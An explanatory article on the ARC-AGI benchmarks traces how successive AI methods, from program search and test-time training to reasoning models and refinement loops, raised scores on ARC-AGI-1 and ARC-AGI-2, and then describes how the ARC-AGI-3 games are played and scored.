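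The Foundation discloses all of this, and the selection suits its stated purpose. ARC Prize defines AGI as having arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Anyone looking for such tasks has to select for them, and finding even a few hundred proves that they exist. But the gap between human and AI scores at launch, such as 100% against less than 1% for the games, does not show how common such tasks are or how far people lead machines in reasoning generally.

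This kind of selection may also be one reason scores rise quickly after a launch, since the puzzles target the weaknesses of particular models. When a new model does well, though, this bias makes its score stronger evidence in its favour. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the average tester, even though the Foundation had picked the puzzles because people could solve them. But the testers were seeing this kind of puzzle for the first time, while the model may have trained on many such puzzles.

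## Larger models or more computation per puzzle: how ARC-AGI-1 was solved

ARC-AGI-1 took longer to solve than either of the later versions. Chollet published it in 2019, and no single system scored above 56% on the hidden puzzles until December 2024. By June 2026 the best models were scoring 98.5%.

AI developers can use extra computation in two ways. Training scaling, which AI companies mostly relied on from 2019 to 2024, means training a larger model on more text. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each problem, by letting a model reason at length or by collecting many attempts and choosing among them. On most benchmarks, scores rose steadily as models grew, so the limits of training scaling were hard to see. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved during those years, then rose quickly once systems started to use more computation on each puzzle.

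### Larger base models gained little

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Training runs grew by orders of magnitude in those four years. Most other base models did no better. Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5% in 2024, and ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 4.4% in mid-2025.

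Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception among base models, which otherwise scored near zero. It got 14% on the semi-private set, so something in how Anthropic trained it evidently helped. But a hand-built program had scored higher four years earlier.

Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, it retrieves the program that fits best and applies it. This can work very well on familiar problems, but a base model has no stored program for a puzzle with a new rule and can't assemble one on the spot.

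A less damning explanation is that base models start writing the answer grid immediately, so they have to settle on a rule before they write the first digit. If this is the main problem, the same model should do much better when it gets more attempts and a way to check them.

### Searching for a program

From the start, people had approached the puzzles by checking attempts against the examples. The brute-force program that beat 912 other teams in the 2020 competition, with a score of about 20%, worked this way. Such a program has a hand-written library of operations, such as "flip the grid", "crop to the largest object" or "drop every coloured cell to the floor". It applies each operation to the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. If no single operation works, it tries every pair, then every chain of three, and so on. When a chain reproduces all the example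 outputs, the program applies it to the test input.

If "drop every coloured cell" is in the library, the program can solve the falling puzzle almost instantly. If it isn't, the program has to build it from smaller operations, and the number of possible chains soon becomes unmanageable. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 chains of two and 100 million chains of four. This kind of search dominated for another three years, and the best score was still only 33% when the 2024 competition began, according to ARC Prize (2024).

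*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes how Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a language model in place of the hand-written library. GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and Greenblatt's software ran them on the examples and selected programs that gave the right outputs.

This works even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose only one in 1,000 of its programs is correct. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 5,000 attempts will include at least one correct program more than 99% of the time. Testing each program on the examples then eliminates nearly all the wrong ones, since a wrong program rarely reproduces three whole grids by luck.

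The 50% in Greenblatt's title is for public puzzles. On the Foundation's leaderboard, the system scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one, while GPT-4o alone scored 5% and 9%. Greenblatt found that accuracy kept rising with more computation per puzzle. By the end of 2024, Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% on the semi-private set with a related system, which also revised its most promising programs.

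Greenblatt did not retrain GPT-4o, so the model could already write many of the right programs, though not reliably. This supports the explanation that base models had too little computation per puzzle. The Foundation later said that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4" and match the results of OpenAI's o3. That may be true, because 43% is well short of o3's score, but more computation helped raise a closely related model from 5% to 43%. Part of that gain came from Greenblatt's prompts and from the Python interpreter, which gave the system a reliable check that the model lacked by itself.

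### Retraining on three examples

The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 competition, used test-time training, which means briefly retraining the model on each new puzzle's own examples before it answers. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The team scored 53.5% on the private set. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code.

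Test-time training usually begins with a language model that has already practised on many grid puzzles. When a new puzzle arrives, the software goes through these steps:

1. It hides the output of one example and treats that example as the test, with the remaining examples as the clues. A puzzle with three examples gives three practice puzzles, all with known answers.
2. It makes many variants of each practice puzzle by rotating the grids, mirroring them and swapping colours. There are eight combinations of rotation and mirroring, so three practice puzzles become 24 before any colours change.
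3. It trains the model on these variants for a short time, which adjusts the weights slightly.
4. It has the retrained model solve several variants of the real test, turns the answers back to the original orientation and colours, and submits the most common ones.

Then it throws the adjusted weights away and starts again for the next puzzle.

Training a neural network on three examples normally just makes it memorize them, but the variants make memorizing much less useful. In the falling puzzle, a quarter turn makes the cells fall sideways, and another variant changes the 5 that rests on a 6 into a 2 that rests on a 9, so the model can't rely on any fixed colour or direction. In every variant, though, cells slide one way until they hit an edge or another cell. The model has also already learned a good deal about grids, so a small adjustment can be enough. Chollet and colleagues describe the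 result as weights that represent a solver for one particular task.

*ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues in which a model solved 5 puzzles without test-time training and 29 with it.

Competitors in 2024 also found that writing a program and predicting the grid directly tend to solve different puzzles, so combining the two helps. By December 2024, a large ensemble of competition entries scored 81% on the private set. Some of that score may be due to overfitting, because the private set had only 100 puzzles, unchanged since 2019, and teams had submitted about 10,000 entries over the years. Teams received a score for each entry, so they could learn a little about what worked on those particular puzzles.

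The public leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times as much computation as the competition and let entrants use the strongest commercial models. Its best score was 53.6%, almost the same as the ARChitects' 53.5%. The two sets of puzzles may differ in difficulty, but the way a system uses computation seems able to matter as much as the amount.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. ARC Prize measured its score on the semi-private set at 18%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Long reasoning did not yet look like a breakthrough, because o1-preview scored only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each took 0.3.

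In December 2024 the Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, known as o3-preview. OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of computation, which differed in how many samples (separate attempts) the model made at each puzzle:

| | Less computation | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
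| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Only the cheaper run met the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and it ranked first with a score of 75.7%. The other run cost an estimated $456,000 for the same 100 puzzles.

On the semi-private set, each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both levels of computation, so the extra computation went into more samples rather than longer ones. Test-time scaling cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 24.3% to 12.5%, but it took 170 times as many tokens.

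OpenAI did not explain how the system chose its answers from up to 1,024 samples, though a vote among them is one common method. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each of which works like a program written in English, and that a second model judges which are promising. He noted that a computer can check a Python program by running it on the examples, whereas a chain of thought needs a model to judge it, and that model may be wrong.

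The costs in the table are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the first published figure for the cheaper run on the public set, $6,677. The Foundation later recalculated its costs using the price of o1-pro, and then the price of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. This is why its June 2025 comparison still lists o3-preview at $200 per puzzle. The original post gives $167 per puzzle for the cheaper public run, but the number of tokens implies about $22, so it seems this figure was not updated to o3-pro's price. For comparison, the Foundation had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

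OpenAI also told the Foundation that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which would be 300 of the 400. This broke no rule, because those puzzles are meant for training. But the Foundation had no version to test without that training, and it could not say how much the training had helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, the released model had less computation available per problem, was not trained directly on ARC puzzles, could take in images and was tuned for chat and other products. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles in April, too few for an official score. By June the Foundation had a full result at that setting, 60.8% at about $0.50 per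 puzzle.

The gap between 60.8% and the preview's 75.7% could come from any of OpenAI's changes. The three scores of the released model are more informative, because they come from one model at different reasoning settings. Going from low to high added about 20 points with no further training. (Medium failed to return seven answers, which counted as wrong, so its 53% is a little low.)

More reasoning didn't always help. On puzzles that both the medium and high settings solved, the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers. The fastest answers were also more often right. This doesn't necessarily mean that long reasoning does harm, since a model probably reasons longest about the puzzles that are hardest for it.

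The o3 results show that larger base models were not the only way to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores. They do not fully separate the two kinds of scaling, because a reasoning model needs additional training before it can make good use of a long chain of thought. Its gains at test time therefore depend partly on computation used during that training.

### Networks with a few million parameters

In 2025 several researchers got moderate scores from networks that were tiny compared with language models. A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 0%.

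The Singapore lab Sapient reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, scored 41% on the public evaluation puzzles. HRM proposes an output grid, feeds the proposal back into itself, and either revises it or stops. Inside this loop, a slow module for planning alternates with a fast module for details. Sapient says the brain inspired this design.

The Foundation tested HRM on hidden puzzles, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the semi-private set. The drop from 41% was fairly large, but smaller than one would expect if the network had merely memorized public puzzles. The Foundation then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time to see which parts matter.

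The brain-inspired part mattered little. When the Foundation replaced the two modules with a same-sized transformer (the standard design for language models), the score came within about five points of the original. The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with many rounds of revision scored over 15 points higher than one trained without, even when both had a single pass at test time.

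HRM also learned mostly from the puzzles it would be tested on. Sapient trained it on the examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks, but not on the test answers for those 400. When the Foundation trained it on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still scored 31%. HRM's training is therefore close to test-time training, except that it starts from random weights instead of a language model.

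When HRM solves a test, it receives only the test input and an identification number for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. The rule for that number must already be stored in its weights, so HRM cannot attempt a puzzle without first training on it.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times using the question and the current draft, then rewrites the draft. ARC Prize (2025) reports that TRM scored 45%.

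*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined where that score comes from. Voting over 1,000 samples, made from transformed versions of each puzzle, accounted for almost 11 points. When the study replaced the identification numbers with blank or random ones, accuracy fell to zero. That drop is to be expected, because the number is TRM's only link to the examples it learned from, and without those examples even a person could only guess the rule.

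Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further with CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and looks for the shortest description of the grids. Describing a grid with a rule such as "cells fall" takes less space than listing every cell, so the shortest description tends to use the rule. This is a practical method related to the shortest-program idea in Chollet's formula. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the 2020 winner solved on the private set.

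Later networks scored higher. A February 2026 list in Wizwand's *Abstract Visual Reasoning on ARC-AGI 1* shows Loop-ViT at 65.8% with 18 million parameters and at 60.1% with 3.8 million. These are probably scores on public puzzles, since the same list shows HRM at about 40%, close to its public score.

These results make it hard to argue that GPT-3 failed for lack of size, since it has 25,000 times as many parameters as TRM. But a small network is not necessarily cheap to use, because it has to be trained again for new puzzles. The Foundation's run of HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle, including training. That was about three times as much as o3 at its high setting in June 2025, for roughly half the score. As trained, HRM and TRM can only solve these puzzles, while o3 could also write code or answer questions about history.

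### Whether base models are still poor

*ARC-AGI-3* says that, as of March 2026, the latest base models "still perform poorly on ARC-AGI-1". It offers this as evidence that larger models trained on more text cannot generalize to new puzzles without computation at test time, but the passage gives no scores.

The scores from 2024 and mid-2025 support the claim, but there is little later evidence. ARC Prize's leaderboard has a base-model category, but its table of late-2026 results does not mark which scores come from base models. The table lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 22.7% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 53.5%, and either could have been run with or without reasoning.

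In a 2026 forum discussion, a commenter pointed out a possible counterexample. The leaderboard's base-model category included DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, at 57%. That would be about four times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and would seriously damage the Foundation's claim. But another commenter, who had looked at the test logs, reported that the run's reasoning effort was set to "high". If so, the entry is in the wrong category and shows only that a reasoning model scored 57%. The second account is more believable because it explains why the score is so far above those of earlier base models, though neither comment is conclusive.

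The Foundation is probably right that base models do much worse than reasoning models, but its stronger claim, that base models cannot generalize at all, does not follow from their low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one in seven hidden puzzles without extended reasoning, and in Greenblatt's experiment GPT-4o wrote correct programs for many puzzles it usually got wrong.

### From o3 to 98.5%

After o3, companies kept improving their models as well as letting them reason. In June 2025, Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that its July 2026 successor scored 97.5% at both the High and the Max reasoning settings. Since the extra reasoning at Max added nothing, thinking time was no longer limiting scores. Most of the improvement between the two models must have come from how Anthropic built and trained them, but outsiders cannot tell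 how much was due to size, better data or more training in reasoning.

Smaller models improved too. ARC Prize lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, at 87.5% in August 2026. This is the same score that o3-preview reached with 1,024 samples and an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1, scored 15.8% in early 2025, and the company's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% in September 2026.

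Reasoning also helps on other benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by June 2026, and the leading models released since then have mostly matched that score without exceeding it. The two people who tried the private puzzles did about as well. The semi-private set has about 100 puzzles, so a model that scores 98.5% fails only one or two, and so many identical scores suggest that the models are failing the same ones. On the public evaluation set, Opus 5 solved all but four of the 400 puzzles in at least one of the two settings.

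## Checking and revising answers: how ARC-AGI-2 was solved

AI systems solved ARC-AGI-2 much sooner after its release than they did the first version. When the Foundation released it in March 2025, the best systems solved a few percent of the puzzles. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was solving 85%. Much of the progress came from systems that check a proposed answer against the puzzle's examples and try again if it fails. At first, outside developers wrote software around a model to do this. Later models did more of it in their own reasoning.

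### Rules that interact

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, long before reasoning models existed. The designers were then mainly worried about brute-force search, so they wanted rules that a program could not find by trying every combination of operations. They also dropped the tasks that programs had solved in the 2020 contest.

In the first version, a single rule such as "objects fall down" often covers a whole task. *ARC-AGI-2* describes tasks in which several rules apply at once. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that has its shape. In another, shapes stack up at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outlines determines which side. In other tasks, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver has to place them in order.

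Some puzzles define their own symbols. In task e3721c99, the grid contains a few coloured rectangles with holes, which serve as a key. The solver has to give every other shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. If the red rectangle has two holes, all the two-holed shapes turn red. The rule is simple once explained, but the solver first has to realize that the rectangles stand for something, and red means "two holes" only in this puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported at launch that AI systems looked for symmetries and mirror images in such grids but never treated the shapes as symbols with a meaning. The same systems could consistently find the rules when a task had only one or very few.

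Longer rules are hard to find by brute-force search because the number of chains of operations to try grows so fast. A rule that depends on a marker is even harder, because a plain chain of operations can't express a condition such as "if the outline is blue, go left".

### Scores at launch

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, Kamradt said that language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits (quoted in Willison, 2025). By May 2025, o3 at its medium setting had the highest score in the Foundation's tests, at 3.0%. The same model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1. The program that won the 2020 contest scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the ARChitects' 2024 system dropped from 56% to 2.5%.

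The set has 120 puzzles, so a score of 3% means three or four solved. The Foundation treats anything under 5% as noise, so these scores are weak evidence of which system was better. They do show that long reasoning, as it worked in early 2025, was not enough for the second version, even though it had just raised scores so much on the first.

### Propose, check, revise

As in ARC-AGI-1, every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with examples whose answers are known, which helps any solver. A refinement loop uses these examples to test programs written by a model. The software prompts the model for a program, runs the program on the example inputs, shows the model what went wrong and prompts it for a better one.

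In the puzzle with falling cells, the model might first write a program that turns the grid upside down. This program reproduces Example 1, but on Example 2 it puts the 4 in the top row. The software sends the program back to the model with its incorrect output and the correct grid. The model's second program moves every coloured cell to the bottom row, which fixes Example 2 but fails on Example 3, because the 5 and the 6 land in the same place and one disappears. After seeing that error, the model writes a third program, which fills each column from the bottom up and gets all three examples right.

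The software usually revises many programs in parallel and puts more effort into those that came closest. It may end up with several programs that pass every example but produce different answers for the test. One might work only on grids three cells wide, which is enough for every example in the falling puzzle but fails on the test. A common remedy is to submit the two answers that the most programs produce, since the rules allow two attempts.

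Jeremy Berman had led the first version's public leaderboard with a loop of this kind, but he changed the method for ARC-AGI-2. He explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules behind the new puzzles were often too complicated to express in Python without clumsy, brittle code. The new system therefore evolves instructions in plain English. A second model follows the instructions on the example grids, and the software scores the results. The disadvantage is that a model may follow correct instructions incorrectly, whereas a Python program runs the same way every time.

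It isn't clear that English worked much better than Python. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists Berman's system, which used the model Grok 4, at 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's system, which used Python, scored 26.0%, or about four fewer puzzles. Pang's system saves useful code in a library so that later programs can build on it.

The model inside the loop probably matters more than the language it writes in, because feedback helps little if the model never gets close to the right program. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work on Python programs for the offline competition that ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120.

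### Loops outside and inside the model

The best-known loop of 2025 came from the company Poetiq. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised the score of Gemini 3 Pro, a model Poetiq could not retrain, from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

Two months later Johan Land reached 72.9% with a different approach. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) addresses the difficulty of picking the right answer from many candidates when a model's reasoning can be fluent and coherent but wrong. Land's solver generates candidates independently by reasoning in text, looking at images and writing code. A judge model then reads the reasoning behind all of them in one long prompt and chooses between them. The Foundation had called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement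 Loop", but Land's result suggests that generating varied answers and choosing well between them can also produce high scores.

A reasoning model can also go through the cycle by itself, within its chain of thought. ARC Prize (2025) gives an excerpt in which Claude Opus 4.5 concludes that its solution "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and re-examines the grid.

The inner loop checks ideas less reliably, because the model has to work out the example grids in its chain of thought and can get a cell wrong. But it can drop a bad idea after one sentence, while an outer loop has to wait for a whole program. The chain of thought also includes why earlier ideas failed, whereas an outer loop passes on only what its developer chose to include. And AI companies can improve the inner loop by training, because the puzzles make it easy to tell which chains of thought ended in the right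 answer.

In December 2025 the Foundation predicted that general-purpose versions of these loops would move "behind the API", into the commercial systems themselves. The scores since then fit this prediction:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
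| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's solver | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score at half the cost, with no outside loop. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then reached 84.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher for less than a twentieth of what Land's solver cost. The Foundation's human panel cost about $17 per puzzle, according to The Decoder. Poetiq's and Land's systems cost more than the panel, and GPT-5.5 cost much less.

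This doesn't prove that better inner loops caused the gains. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, data and training, and they may have been trained on similar puzzles. Companies don't disclose everything that happens behind an API, and some of the expensive products may run several attempts and choose among them, which would be an outer loop that customers can't see.

### What more thinking buys

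GPT-5.5 can run at several effort levels, which vary the amount of thinking without changing the model. On the Foundation's leaderboard, its scores range from 33.0% at $0.35 per puzzle to 85.0% at $1.87, about five times the cost.

That is a far larger gain from extra tokens than o3-preview got on ARC-AGI-1, where using 170 times as many only halved the share of unsolved puzzles. This is probably partly because o3-preview used the extra tokens to make more attempts of the same length, while GPT-5.5 used them to think longer before answering. A puzzle with several interacting rules may need one long chain of thought rather than a thousand short ones. But o3-preview also started from a much higher score, and the last few unsolved puzzles are usually the hardest.

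Some models gain more from thinking than others. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) cites the Foundation's scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which were 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at extra-high effort, where it cost $0.45 per puzzle. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by about ten points at low effort and by more than 40 at extra-high.

### From 85% to 95.8%

Scores kept rising through 2026, though more slowly. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July, GPT-6 at 95.0% in September and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November, a gain of one puzzle over GPT-6.

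DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 72.9% in September, the same score Land's elaborate solver had achieved in February. An October update raised its score to 78.1%.

The best models are close to saturating ARC-AGI-2, but the test still separates weaker ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both score 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3 scores 60.4%, almost 18 points lower than V4.1 Flash. One of the Foundation's aims was a wider useful range of scores, and the harder rules achieved that.

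### The offline competition

Entrants to the Kaggle competition have far less to work with. Their software runs on four Nvidia L4s, modest graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and has twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, which is equivalent to 12 minutes on one card per puzzle.

NVARC, the team that won in 2025 with a score of 24%, did most of its computing before the contest. According to NVIDIA, the team used larger open models to generate varied synthetic puzzles, then trained small models on them. During the contest, the small models only had to recognize and adapt familiar patterns, with some test-time training on each puzzle's examples. This kept the cost to $0.20 per puzzle, not counting the preparation.

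The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, using a model that revises whole grids. The model starts with every cell of the answer masked and fills the cells in. The team describes feeding the model's guesses back to it so that it could improve on them, which is a refinement loop without any program.

The 2026 competition was the last to use ARC-AGI-2, so under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would go to the top entry whatever its score, with a bonus for passing 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and *ARC Prize 2026* reports that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's score equals 109.5 puzzles out of 120 (a puzzle with two test grids can earn half a point). GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, or 115 out of 120, on a different hidden set that the Foundation designed to be equally hard.

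News coverage of the win, including EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), barely describes how Chen's system works, although the rules required its code to be public. Nguyen and Trinh's lower-scoring 2026 entry gives an idea of the engineering involved. They tried three open models within the contest's limits and made 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles.

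They started with NVARC's released model, which has 4 billion parameters and averaged 29.0%. Further training on 1,920 real tasks and better use of the four cards raised the average to 33.1%. They also wrote a generator that produced almost 96,000 new puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, but training on these didn't help. NVARC's model had already seen millions of synthetic samples, and the new puzzles were not much like the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the new pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

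The second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reasons at length, so time was the main constraint. Nguyen and Trinh could generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 per test grid, which is enough for one long attempt at each grid but not two. Their software therefore attempted every grid once before starting any second attempts. It also strictly limited how long the model could think, but the answers the model had to give when it reached the limit were rarely right. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program, which the software checked on the examples. When a program passed, its output was a very reliable second answer.

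The score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, slightly above the Foundation's result for the unmodified model with no time limit. Nguyen and Trinh had also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct chains of thought, but they credit most of the gain to how they ran it.

Their best score, 56.7%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This model has 125 billion parameters, divided into many small networks called experts, and uses only 6 billion parameters for each token. That makes it fast, but the unused experts still take up memory. Nguyen and Trinh deleted more than 40% of the experts, mostly those that contributed least on sample problems. This and other savings made room for 3.6 times as much text, so the model could work on more puzzles at once. They also gave it a tool for checking its programs.

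The jump from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026 came without any increase in the contest's hardware limits. Entrants had much better open models to start from, and they learned to use their computing time more efficiently. Nguyen and Trinh's results suggest that both mattered.

Two other entries did surprisingly well for such small models. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. The 7-million-parameter TRM had scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 the year before.

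The other entry brought back symbolic search. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's grids, using simple pattern-matchers for things such as objects to guide the search. It solved 13.3% of the public evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each, so the new rules did not block search entirely. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.5% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That may not be much of an improvement, since NVARC's model averaged 29.0% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and scores for identical setups typically varied by about two points.

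### Why harnesses caused little trouble here

Poetiq's loop and Land's solver are harnesses that raised scores by a lot, but people argued about them far less than they later did about harnesses for the games.

A grid puzzle fits into a single prompt, so nobody could complain that the Foundation's minimal setup had held back their model. When Poetiq's system arrived, the Foundation created a separate leaderboard category called "Model Refinements". Readers could then compare Gemini 3 Pro's score of 31% with the 54% it reached using Poetiq's loop for checking and revising answers, and see the price of each.

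The Foundation also ran the harnesses on hidden puzzles itself. It still does this for semi-private results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Chollet and colleagues called the loops they had seen "domain-specific", and by Chollet's definition of intelligence, a strategy that a developer designs for these puzzles should count as the developer's contribution. But the question of credit soon stopped mattering in practice, because GPT-5.5 beat Land's record by 12 points within three months, without a harness.

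## The ARC-AGI-3 games and how play is scored

A grid puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at once, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game the player has to collect it by making moves. Every move counts against the score, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a system solved half of the games.

### What a player meets

Each cell of the 64-by-64 grid has one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, and models receive it as text. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Most games use only some of these. A game played with four arrow keys allows four moves per turn, while a game played by clicking allows 4,096. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

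The Foundation tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and which actions are available. According to ARC Prize, the human testers got the same information. Each game has a proper name, but the Foundation keeps it secret because it might give away the idea of the game. The public sees only a four-character code, such as ls20.

Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 between them. The first level is deliberately easy because it has to serve as the instructions. Later levels add new elements and combine them with old ones. The designers tried to avoid games that only repeat one idea on a larger map. Players must beat the levels in order, so a player who can't beat level 4 never reaches level 5.

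A player who fails a level can restart it. The games are deterministic, meaning that the same moves always lead to the same result, so a failed attempt can teach the player a lot. But according to the game description in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a reset counts as an action and doesn't erase the actions already taken on that level.

### One game: ls20

In ls20 the player uses the arrow keys to carry a symbol across a map to a goal. The symbol has to match the one at the goal, and at first it doesn't. Touching an object somewhere on the map changes the symbol. A new player knows none of this and may well reach the goal early, find that nothing happens, and have to work out why.

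Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how the preview version of the game developed from there. Level 1 required only moving around and changing the symbol's shape. A bar on the screen showed how many steps remained before the level restarted, and level 2 added pellets that refilled it. In level 3 the symbol's colour had to match as well. By level 8, the player could see only part of the map. (The released game has seven levels.)

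Each addition can trip up a player who has learned the earlier levels slightly imprecisely. *Schema* (2026), which describes software that has a model write a program simulating the game, reports an example from level 2 of the released game. A version of the system with its error checking switched off had learned that yellow stations refill energy, but assumed that they could be reused. It planned 43 moves that depended on returning to a station. After the first move, there was bare floor where the station had been, but the system played the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy.

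On level 5 the object that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to meet it at the right moment and still have enough energy to reach the goal. Of the 13 people who tried ls20 in the Foundation's tests, six finished all seven levels. The human standard for the whole game is 776 actions.

### Four abilities and one score

The Foundation says that the games test four abilities, all of which ls20 needs:

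- **Exploration** means getting information by acting, for example by touching an unknown object to see what it does.
- **Modelling** means turning what happened into rules that predict what will happen next, such as "each station works once".
- **Goal-setting** means deciding what to aim for when nobody has said, such as making the two symbols match.
- **Planning and execution** means finding a route that does everything in the right order, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

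The score doesn't show which of these a player lacked. A model that never guesses the goal of ls20 and a model that guesses it but keeps running out of energy can both score zero. Someone has to read the recorded moves to tell them apart.

In the 2025 preview, ARC Prize listed memory as one of the four, meaning how a player chooses to store experience for later use. The 2026 list leaves it out, although a player still needs memory in a game that takes hundreds of moves.

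### Screening out lucky wins

Some of the preview games were too easy to beat by luck, as the Foundation admitted at the time. Rudakov and colleagues had a program press buttons at random for 4,000 actions in each of the three hidden preview games. It beat six levels, while the best entry built on a language model had beaten five.

For the full release, the Foundation therefore ran automatic checks on each game. In one check, a random player took up to 50,000 steps and was not supposed to beat any level. In another, it took a million steps, and every level after the first had to remain unbeaten.

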